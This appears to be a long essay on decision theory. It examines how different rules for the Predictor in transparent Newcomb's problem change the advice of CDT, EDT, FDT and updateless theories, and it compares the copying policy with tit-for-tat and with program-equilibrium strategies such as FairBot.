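The main drawback is still that outsiders can check such forecasts only when the box is full. Arbital mentions players who were indignant at finding the box empty, presumably because they believed they would have left the thousand if the million had been there. It concludes that they are probably wrong about themselves, given the Predictor's accuracy in the cases that anyone could test.

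That inference is weak, because a perfect record with full boxes shows only that the Predictor doesn't fill boxes for people who then take both. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 players would leave the thousand if they saw the million, and that a cautious Predictor fills the box only for the 24 it is surest of. All 24 one-box, so its visible record is perfect. Yet 576 of the 976 players who found an empty box would have one-boxed if it had been full, so most of the 976 would have a right to be indignant. An experimenter could expose such a Predictor by having it record its forecasts, showing a full box to some randomly chosen players, and comparing their choices with the forecasts.

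## What the decision theories advise under each rule

Once the Predictor's rule is complete, every policy has a definite average payoff. Agents following CDT or EDT ignore that average when they stand in front of the boxes, but an agent that chooses a policy before looking relies on it entirely. The choice among the four rules therefore changes what only some of the theories advise.

### Three calculations

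MacDermott and colleagues write D for the agent's act, D̃ for its policy, Obs for what it observes and U for what it ends up with. Agents following the three theories maximise different quantities:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Once the agent can see the contents, the first two formulas only compare the sums in front of it. Agents following EDT or CDT therefore take both boxes whatever they see, and they average $11,000 under each of the four rules. (MacDermott and colleagues' text once has CDT agents one-boxing here, but this is a misprint for "two-box", as their argument and their summary of results make clear.)

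The advice would be the same under the unconditional rule, so the dispute over whether the problem is well posed doesn't touch it.

An agent following EDT loses money on average by looking into the box. It one-boxes and averages $990,000 if the lid stays closed and the Predictor foresees this, but it averages $11,000 if the lid is open. Before looking, it would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the lid closed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that agents following it never assign negative value to information. That holds here under all four rules, since an FDT agent can always ignore what it sees and one-box.

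In the FDT formula, unlike the other two, the agent chooses a policy and doesn't condition on what it has seen. Both changes are necessary to get different advice. If an agent chose a policy but took the full box as given, the best policies would still be those that take both boxes on seeing it full, as the other two formulas advise. MacDermott and colleagues call the combination "updateless". An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest average payoff, which gives the following advice if the filling goes wrong in 1% of games.

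| Rule | On seeing the large box full | On seeing the large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Full-box | One-box | Two-box |
| Empty-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Both-views | One-box | One-box |
| Either-view | Two-box | One-box |

Whether FDT one-boxes in the transparent problem therefore depends on the rule. MacDermott and colleagues use the full-box rule, under which an FDT agent one-boxes when it sees a full box and two-boxes when it sees an empty one. Under the empty-box rule, it does the reverse. The last row assumes that the errors occur in filling the box. If the Predictor instead misreads single responses, always one-boxing is best in that row too.

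The unconditional rule does not assign a payoff to every policy, but only an updateless agent needs it to. The objection that the problem is ill posed therefore applies to the theories that people use to defend leaving the thousand, but not to the theories that recommend taking it.

It doesn't matter much which updateless theory the agent follows. MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories into six types, by whether they are updateless and by whether they are evidential, causal or functional. Under the full-box rule, all three updateless theories advise one-boxing when the agent sees a full box, and the other three advise two-boxing. FDT's unusual notion of dependence, in which an agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output everywhere it runs, doesn't change the advice here. It does matter in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where an updateless agent following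 CDT still defects.

### Choosing one response at a time

An agent that leaves its observations out of the calculation can still go wrong if it works out only the response it needs at the moment. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes such an agent. When it receives an input X, it considers what would follow if its program gave the output Y on X, without discarding the possibilities that X rules out.

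Dai's example is a bet called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $100, but Dai's agent pays anyway because a program that outputs "pay" on heads gains $4,950 on average.

This early version "simply drops the observations", as LessWrong's reference page *updateless decision theory* puts it, and Dai noticed that it sometimes fails to coordinate its responses to different inputs. A revision in February 2010 had the agent choose its whole policy at once. Transparent boxes show why this can matter. Under the both-views rule, the average payoffs are:

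| | Two-boxes on seeing it empty | One-boxes on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxes on seeing it full | $11,000 | $10,010 |
| One-boxes on seeing it full | $10,990 | $990,000 |

Suppose a constant two-boxer reconsiders one response and keeps the other fixed. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box loses it $10 on average, because the Predictor still leaves the box empty, and leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box loses it $990. Neither change is worth making alone, though making both would gain it $979,000.

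The either-view rule has a milder trap. A copier already gets the million in 99% of games. Changing either response alone would make it worse off, but changing both, which would make it a contrarian, would earn it $980 more. The full-box and empty-box rules have no trap because only one response affects whether the Predictor fills the box.

The trap under the both-views rule holds only an agent that is almost certain of its other response. Suppose it sees a full box and thinks there is a probability r that it would one-box on seeing an empty one, whatever it does now. One-boxing then has the higher average if

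r × $979,990 > (1 − r) × $10,

which requires r to be above roughly 1 in 98,000. For the response to an empty box, the corresponding probability is about 1 in 1,000. An agent with a little doubt about itself would therefore climb out. One that is certain it would two-box on seeing an empty box has no reason to one-box on seeing a full one, and its certainty may well be correct.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's original version, FDT faces the same problem, because the agent chooses an output for the observation it has actually made. MacDermott and colleagues instead treat FDT as choosing the whole policy. They say they do this for simplicity, but the difference matters under the both-views rule.

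### The case for leaving the thousand

Under the full-box rule, agents following CDT and EDT would pay up to $979,010 before the forecast for a binding commitment to one-box on seeing the million. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can get the same result without paying by taking the action it would have wanted to commit to. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that agents following FDT don't need binding commitments.

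The rule determines which commitment is worth buying. Under the both-views and empty-box rules, an agent that committed only to one-boxing when it sees a full box would lose $10.

Timing also affects what the theories advise. Dawn Drescher imagines that after the Predictor has filled the boxes, but before the agent has looked, the agent is offered the chance to deposit $1,001, which it gets back only if it one-boxes. With the deposit in place, one-boxing is better by $1 whether or not the million is there. An agent following CDT has no reason to accept, since the deposit can't put the million in the box. An agent following EDT has an excellent reason to accept if it foresees that it would otherwise take both boxes, because making the deposit is then evidence that the million is there. If it doesn't look ahead, it may think it could just as well one-box without a deposit, and it won't pay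 even a small fee. Drescher was unsure whether EDT, as philosophers usually understand it, includes the necessary foresight.

A second argument uses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver expects to be paid in town. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, says this case and the transparent problem are equivalent. The traveller who has reached town is like someone looking at a full box. Topper's driver asks for $1,000, the traveller values survival at $1,000,000, and the driver judges correctly 70% of the time. A traveller who would refuse to pay loses $700,000 on average, while one who would pay loses $300,700.

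The comparison is good for the full-box rule, since the driver only cares what the traveller would do once in town. It doesn't extend to the other rules, because a traveller left in the desert has no payment to make or withhold, so nothing in the story corresponds to one-boxing in front of an empty box. Topper's traveller may also have promised the driver the money, whereas nobody has promised the Predictor anything. Many people think one should keep promises even at a loss, which makes the case for paying easier to accept than the case for one-boxing.

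The third argument is that agents who leave the thousand end up richer. Gibbard and Harper answered that the Predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this can explain the success of a theory already known to give bad advice elsewhere, such as one that chooses acts in alphabetical order. But if it is the only argument against one-boxing, it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is what it is meant to prove.

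### The case for taking it

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says it isn't clear who does better. Of two people looking at a full box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often different agents get to see a full box. Schwarz agrees that this makes sense when deciding what sort of agent to build, but he doesn't think it shows what a person already facing the box should do.

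Schwarz compares the case to blackmail. An agent following FDT refuses to pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining them, because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz objects, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Similarly, someone looking at the million can no longer affect whether it is there. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

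One commenter replied that an infallible Predictor never shows a full box to an agent following CDT, so the supposed success of such agents is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. With a 1% error rate, a constant two-boxer sees a full box in one game in a hundred. Schwarz proposes to compare theories across many decision problems without regard to how the agents got into them. As he recognises, that test leaves out the difference that makes FDT agents richer, and he doesn't claim he can show that it is the right test.

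He also argues that a follower of FDT can do worse over a whole life. Suppose having children would make you miserable, but you value even a miserable existence, and you believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT advises you to have them. This counts against any general claim that FDT agents fare better, but it is less relevant to transparent boxes, where the Predictor responds to the agent's own policy and the agent collects the money.

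Part of Schwarz's criticism depends on the Predictor's rule. He asks what you would get if you saw an empty box and took only that box. The natural answer is nothing, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are committed to answering a million. In his case, though, the Predictor follows the unconditional rule. Under the full-box rule, an FDT agent who sees an empty box takes the thousand, as Schwarz would.

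MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the same intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. An updateless agent violates this principle under all four rules. Under the full-box rule, it does so whenever it sees the million, which happens in 99% of games. Under the empty-box and either-view rules, it does so only in the 1% of games in which it finds an empty box and leaves with nothing.

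In MacAskill's main example, you face two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and Right costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left.

MacAskill says that the predictor simulated you, but not whether the simulated you saw a bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* assumes that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. This is the counterpart of the empty-box rule, because you must be willing to make the sacrifice when you see the bad arrangement in order to get the good one. Being willing to take Left saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, so it has the better average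 outcome unless you value your life at more than about $10²⁶. If the predictor instead forecast what you would do on seeing no bomb, an FDT agent who saw one would pay the $100 and live.

The example is therefore an objection to the reasoning behind leaving the thousand beside a full box under the full-box rule, not to that choice in particular. Anyone who holds that an agent should always carry out the policy with the best average must accept that the agent should choose Left in the version with the clarified forecast, and many people will find that harder to accept than losing $1,000.

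Defenders of FDT answer that the critics misdescribe what the agent controls. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which procedures two physical systems share. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it computes different answers or writes the same answers in a different notation might depend on how its users read the sign.

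The predictor may not be running anything like the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor goes by nationality. An FDT agent would then treat the forecast as a statistical regularity and take both boxes. The same applies to transparent boxes, so even a complete rule for filling the box doesn't settle what FDT advises unless we also know how the predictor makes its forecasts. An updateless version of EDT is less affected, because it needs only a correlation between people's policies and the forecasts.

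The two sides agree about the money but still disagree about what to do, and MacAskill's distinction between evaluating acts and evaluating policies explains why. One can judge an act directly by its consequences, or judge policies by their consequences and an act by whether it fits the best policy. Under the full-box rule, the first approach favours taking the thousand and the second favours leaving it. Saying that FDT "gets the most utility" presupposes a choice between these approaches.

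### An evolutionary simulation

Topper hoped to settle the issue by having agents following CDT and FDT compete in a computer simulation. The Predictor followed the full-box rule and was right 99% of the time. The large box held 10,000 or nothing, and the small one held 1,000. Topper began with 3,000 agents, half of each kind, and ran 100 generations of 100 rounds. After each generation, the program tended to copy agents that had earned more and remove those that had earned less. It also changed a few agents' types at random.

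FDT agents spread through the population. They did so even when every agent initially followed CDT, thanks to the random changes of type. The averages explain this. An FDT agent earns

0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910

per round, and a CDT agent earns

0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100.

Topper then drew two rewards at random between 1 and 1,000,000 and put the larger one in the large box. He also drew the Predictor's accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs. The lowest Predictor accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

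FDT did not lose the other runs. If H is the large reward, L the small one and p the accuracy, leaving the small reward when the large box is full is worthwhile only if L/H < 2 − 1/p. Otherwise an FDT agent also takes both boxes, and the two kinds of agent behave identically. Under Topper's distribution of rewards and accuracies, the condition should hold about 61% of the time, so three runs out of six is unsurprising.

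The simulation confirms that FDT agents win more under the full-box rule. It can't show that leaving the thousand is rational, because the program multiplies agents according to their average winnings, and critics such as Schwarz already grant that FDT agents often have the higher average. An opponent who thinks that each choice should be judged once the box is open will still consider these agents irrational, however much they win.

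Topper's result also depends on the rule. Topper's FDT agents were copiers, taking the small reward when the large box was empty. Under the both-views rule and the same rewards, copiers would average 1,090, slightly less than CDT agents' 1,100, while constant one-boxers would average 9,900. FDT agents that knew the rule could switch to constant one-boxing. A population evolving one response at a time would tend to stay with two-boxing, because each change alone would be a slight disadvantage.

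Schwarz suggests that natural selection might instead produce agents who follow CDT but care about other people, or who are too proud to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would get many of the benefits of FDT in ordinary life. He says they would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks people practically never face that choice.

### An agent that may be in a simulation

One can argue for leaving the thousand without giving up CDT. If the Predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in detail, the agent in front of the boxes can't be sure that it isn't the simulation, and a simulated agent's choice causes the Predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

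Neal works this out for a closed box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulated one, and in either case you care about how much the real one gets. If you are real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If you are simulated, it gains the real participant $1,000,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing under CDT is therefore

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

however accurate the simulation is. Neal recognises that a simulated participant who cared nothing for the real one should choose as if it were real, and would then two-box under CDT. But he finds such indifference bizarre in someone who doesn't know which of the two they are.

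Dawn Drescher argues that Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply even when the boxes are transparent, because the agent still isn't certain what state the world is in. The agent sees the million, but it may be a simulated agent seeing a simulated million, which would tell it nothing about the real box.

The argument works well for a Predictor that follows the full-box rule because it runs a single simulation, with a full box. If the agent is simulated, one-boxing gains the real agent at least $999,000, ignoring errors in filling the box. If the agent is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing if the agent thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is simulated.

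The chance of being in a simulation is much higher. An agent disposed to one-box on seeing the million will see a full box once in the simulation and, in 99% of games, once in reality. If each sighting is equally likely to be the current one, the chance that it is simulated is about 50%. An agent disposed to two-box rarely sees a full box in reality, so on seeing one it should be about 99% sure that it is in a simulation. Making the box transparent therefore strengthens the argument for two-boxers, the agents it is meant to persuade.

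If the agent instead sees an empty box, it knows that it is real, because this Predictor never simulates an empty one, so it takes the thousand. CDT therefore leads to the copying policy, which an updateless agent also chooses under the full-box rule.

The argument is less reliable under the both-views rule, which takes two simulations. Dawn Drescher puts the chance of being simulated at two in three, which is correct before the agent looks. But a simulated agent facing a full box achieves nothing by one-boxing if the other simulated agent two-boxes. If it is sure the other agent will two-box, then under CDT it should two-box too, and the same goes for the other agent. Being unsure whether it is simulated therefore doesn't solve the problem that the agent chooses only one response at a time.

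The advice also depends on how the Predictor works. A commenter on Schwarz's post raised the related idea that the person facing the blackmailer might be hypothetical, a version of you that exists only in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That answer is fair if the forecast comes from abstract reasoning or from statistics about people like him. But he couldn't be sure he is real if the forecast comes from a detailed simulation and Neal is right that such a simulation would be conscious and unable to tell itself apart from the person. A Predictor that goes by nationality simulates nobody, so an agent following CDT that sees its full box should take the thousand as well.

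## How far the comparison with tit-for-tat holds

The LessWrong reader who called the copying policy "tit for tat" also praised tit-for-tat as an excellent strategy that had beaten more complicated ones. If the copying policy shares tit-for-tat's merits, the unconditional rule fails for a sensible way of acting, not just an odd one. Whether it shares them depends on why tit-for-tat does well.

### Axelrod's tournaments

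Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments in which programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. In each round, both players scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0. Over 200 rounds, two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Axelrod (1980) reported the second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

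Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points per match, just ahead of a program with 500. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defect first. The ninth averaged only 401. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, in which the 62 entrants could study these results before writing their programs and did not know how long the matches would be.

Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent in a match. It gains 5 points on an opponent only after that opponent has gained 5 points on it, so it ends every match level or 5 points behind. It won because its matches tended to produce high scores for both players. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that most sports would rank players by matches won, and that tit-for-tat would have come last in the first tournament under that rule. A program that averaged only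 328 points won 12 of its matches.

They also reused the original scores to test a different format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the three group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Its original victory owed much to its results against two weaker programs that its closest rivals handled badly.

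Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code from the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it, submitted by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. Tit-for-tat remained the most frequent winner when they added as many as four newer strategies. But in a field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's was the highest-ranked original entry, in 16th place, and strategies trained by computer took 11 of the top 15 places.

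Knight and colleagues explain that many entrants in the second tournament had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to get along with it, so it had many cooperative opponents. In a blog post about the work, *A new preprint* (2025), Knight calls it a mistake to generalise from that tournament. Tit-for-tat is a good strategy against the right opponents, but the LessWrong reader's praise suggests it is better than that.

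### One round against a Predictor

Tit-for-tat gives a forward-looking opponent a reason to cooperate. With Axelrod's payoffs, someone who defects against it once gains 2 points immediately, then loses 3 in the next round if they go back to cooperating. Defecting isn't worth it if the chance of a next round is at least two in three. Under the second tournament's rules, that chance was over 99%. With the stakes of Newcomb's problem, the defector would gain $1,000 and then lose $1,000,000, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a next round would be enough.

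An agent in front of transparent boxes has no next round. The Predictor has already finished, so the agent cannot reward it for filling the box or punish it for leaving the box empty. The copying policy could influence the Predictor only if the Predictor foresees it.

A tit-for-tat player reacts to a move the other player has already made, and that move didn't have to match the reaction. Any combination of strategies therefore produces some sequence of moves. Suppose tit-for-tat plays a contrarian who opens by cooperating and afterwards does the opposite of tit-for-tat's last move. Both cooperate, then only tit-for-tat does, then neither does, then only the contrarian does, and the cycle repeats. Each averages 2.25 points per round. The contrarian is a poor partner, but its strategy causes no contradiction. Under the unconditional rule, by contrast, the contents of the box have to match the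 agent's reaction to those same contents.

Unlike the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, who also wants points, the Predictor only wants to be right. So a copier that sees an empty box and takes the thousand doesn't harm the Predictor, and even confirms the forecast.

We can replace the Predictor with a rival who also knows the agent's policy and moves first, but who has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Filling the box then counts as cooperating and leaving it empty as defecting.

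| Agent's policy | Rival gets by filling the box | Rival gets by leaving it empty | Rival's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Leave it empty |
| Constant two-boxer | $0 | $1,000 | Leave it empty |
| Copying policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Fill it |
| Contrarian policy | $0 | $1,001,000 | Leave it empty |

The rival fills the box only for copiers and exploits constant one-boxers, who would cooperate whatever it did. Copying is by far the best policy against it, for much the same reason that tit-for-tat does better than unconditional cooperation against players who exploit the generous. The Predictor, however, never exploits anyone. Constant one-boxers are meant to find a full box under all four completed rules, so an agent doesn't need to threaten anything to get the million.

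### The clause that the copying policy leaves out

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and after that copies the other player's last move. The copying policy has no rule for the first round. This difference is easy to overlook because it concerns only one round out of 200, but the first-round rule can determine what happens in all the others.

Suppose that two players both follow the second clause, and that we leave their opening moves open.

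| Opening moves | What follows | Points for each player in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both always cooperate | 600 |
| Both defect | Both always defect | 200 |
| One cooperates and one defects | They take turns defecting | 500 |

In each of these histories, both players follow the second clause by copying each other's last move from the second round on. That clause therefore can't explain why two tit-for-tat players score 600 rather than 200. They score 600 because the first clause requires both to cooperate in the first round, when there is nothing to copy.

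A copier and a Predictor that follows the unconditional rule are in the position of two players with no opening moves. The two histories open to them are the copying policy's two fixed points, and nothing in the policy favours either. (Taking turns is impossible, since there is only one box and one choice.)

The agent can't simply add tit-for-tat's instruction for what to do before seeing any moves, because the Predictor always moves first and the boxes are transparent, so the instruction would never apply. Someone who pictures the copier as a tit-for-tat player may wrongly assume that it starts by cooperating and so ends up with the million.

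Even in the iterated game, the first clause settles the outcome only if the players carry out their moves correctly. If each move has a small chance of coming out wrong, two tit-for-tat players will take turns defecting after one accidental defection, until another accident leads them back to cooperation, into constant defection, or neither. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points per round instead of 3, however rare the accidents are. By then their opening cooperation no longer affects their moves. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of being reversed, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat finished below Borufsen's entry, which came tenth.

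### Programs that read each other

Players can also respond to each other in a single round if they are computer programs that can read each other's code. Such programs resemble the copier and the Predictor more closely than tit-for-tat does, because they have no previous round to respond to. Researchers have found several ways to make them cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each includes something that serves the same purpose as the first clause.

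Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) considers people who submit programs to play a game for them. Each program can read the other's text and compare it with its own. Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program defects, so the one who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Since neither person can gain by switching alone, the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

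This program avoids circularity because it doesn't predict what the other program will do. It only compares the two programs' texts and cooperates if they match, because its programmer wrote that rule into it. This makes cooperation fragile. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that an extra space is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Rewording one program's rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" has the same effect.

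The program also responds to its opponents' text rather than their behaviour. Oesterheld says most people would want a fair decision problem to depend on an agent's behaviour, although he doesn't think this condition is sufficient. By that standard, the program resembles the Predictor that hates followers of a certain decision theory.

Reading code doesn't favour cooperation by itself either. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff that the others can't stop it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual defection, since two players who each submit a program that always defects are in equilibrium.

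#### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each has to prove that the other will cooperate, which the other does only if it finds such a proof. It seems that neither could begin, so one might expect both to defect.

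FairBot and its copy both cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and write □P for "there is a proof of P".

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □P → P.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system in which it looks for proofs can prove it.
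3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove □P → P can also prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

Löb's theorem in its original form puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, extends the theorem to limited searches. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) work with a limited version of FairBot called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates with its copy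 if its search limit is high enough.

FairBot defects by default, so its default can't be why it cooperates with its copy. We can check this by reversing the program, so that it defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Let Q be the statement that this program defects against its copy. If there is a proof of Q, the program finds it and defects, so □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem there is a proof of Q, so both programs defect and do worse than two FairBots would, even though they cooperate by default.

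The result depends on which outcome the program tries to prove, just as the order of the Predictor's simulations determined what copiers found in the box. So the counterpart of tit-for-tat's first clause can be the order of a search instead of an opening move.

#### Cooperating after a simulation

If a program is as hard to interpret as a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, but one can still run it. An obvious strategy is to simulate the opponent and copy its simulated move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever makes a move.

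Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise does what the opponent does against this program. Suppose it plays a copy of itself. It may simulate the copy, which may simulate it in turn, but sooner or later one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. The program that was simulating it copies this, and so on back to the start. If c is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then

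c = ε + (1 − ε)c,

which gives c = 1 for any ε above zero. If ε is exactly zero, the equation becomes c = c, and any probability satisfies it.

Oesterheld compares his program with tit-for-tat, since both "start" by cooperating and then copy what the opponent did in "the last round". The rounds exist only in the simulations, but the likeness goes further than the wording. Take the payoffs from the AXRP interview, where each player can either gain 1 or give the other player 3. An opponent that cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's program receives, on average,

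(1 − p) × 1 + 3 × [ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best to cooperate every time. In a repeated game with the same payoffs, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 and then loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Defecting is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of a next round is at least 1/3. The chance of 1 − ε that the simulations continue has the same effect as an equal chance that the repeated game continues.

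*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this method. The original program can remember only one imagined round, and it works badly with three players. Each program would then have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is small, new simulations would start faster than existing ones finish.

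Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε to find how many imagined rounds have already taken place. It then simulates every program in each of those earlier rounds by passing on the sequence with some of its first numbers removed. A simulated program can't detect that any rounds follow its own. With this method, programs can sustain any payoffs that independent choices could produce and that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs that rely on simulation can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can.

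These programs can follow far more complicated strategies than tit-for-tat, but each still needs an instruction for the first round, when no rounds have yet taken place. The copying policy has no such instruction, because it covers only a full box and an empty box, not the case where there is no box to look at.

### A Predictor that sometimes fills the box outright

We can give Newcomb's Predictor the same method. With a small probability e, it fills the large box without considering the agent. Otherwise, it simulates the agent in front of a box filled or left empty by this same procedure, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. As before, the simulated agent can't tell that it is in a simulation.

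Let q be the chance that the box is full. The simulated agent also sees a full box with probability q, since the procedure is the same. If a and b are again the agent's chances of one-boxing on seeing a full box and an empty one, then

q = e + (1 − e)[qa + (1 − q)b].

For a constant two-boxer, a and b are both 0, so q = e. For a copier, the equation is q = e + (1 − e)q, as for Oesterheld's program, so q = 1. For a contrarian, it is q = e + (1 − e)(1 − q), so q = 1/(2 − e).

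In the chain of simulations, the innermost large box is always full because the Predictor filled it outright. A copier who sees it full takes only that box, so the Predictor fills the next one too, and this continues up to the real box. A contrarian who sees the innermost box full takes both boxes, so the Predictor leaves the next large box empty. The contrarian takes only the large box when it is empty, so the Predictor fills the one after that. The contents keep alternating, so the real box is full if the number of simulations is even.

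Suppose that with probability e the Predictor leaves the box empty outright, and otherwise proceeds as before. The innermost box is then always empty. A copier takes both boxes there and at every later stage, so it never finds the million.

| Policy | Chance of a full box, if the outright act is to fill it | Average payoff at e = 1% | Chance of a full box, if the outright act is to leave it empty | Average payoff at e = 1% |
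|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxer | 1 | $1,000,000 | 1 − e | $990,000 |
| Constant two-boxer | e | $11,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Copying policy | 1 | $1,000,000 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Contrarian policy | 1/(2 − e) | $503,015 | (1 − e)/(2 − e) | $497,985 |

Changing the outright act costs the constant agents $10,000 each and the contrarian about $5,000, but it costs the copier $999,000. As the outright act becomes rarer, with e shrinking towards zero, the two versions of the Predictor come to treat every other policy alike, but a copier still always finds a full box with one version and an empty box with the other. If e is exactly zero, the simulations never end and the Predictor never decides whether to fill the box.

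In this story the Predictor, not the agent, plays tit-for-tat. The Predictor makes an opening move and then copies the agent, while the agent only copies. How well the agent does depends entirely on whether the Predictor happens to cooperate first.

A slightly more generous agent is less dependent on the Predictor. Suppose it one-boxes whenever it sees a full box, and also one time in ten when it sees an empty one. Even if the Predictor leaves the box empty outright in 1% of cases, the equation becomes q = 0.99 × [q + 0.1(1 − q)], so the agent sees a full box about 91% of the time. It averages about $908,000, compared with the strict copier's $1,000. The agent can't make an opening move, but occasionally one-boxing on an empty box has a similar effect. The iterated game has a similar strategy, generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected and so can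 escape from a run of retaliation.

Like tit-for-tat, the copier is vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose the Predictor whose outright act is to fill the box, again with e at 1%, misreads the simulated agent's choice 1% of the time. With 99 simulations on average, there are many chances for a mistake, and a copier passes each one on. Its chance of a full box falls from 100% to about 67%. A constant one-boxer takes one box regardless of earlier mistakes, so it still finds a full box 99% of the time.

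### Conditions that depend on conditions

Yudkowsky recognised a related difficulty in his timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He said the theory works only where the other agent's decision depends on your choice alone, either because the problem says so, as in Newcomb's problem, or because the two agents are alike, as in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. His example of a harder case was an agent that cooperates only if you would cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't. If it expects you to cooperate unconditionally, it defects. He didn't know how to resolve the resulting "infinite regress of conditionality" except in cases of predictable symmetry.

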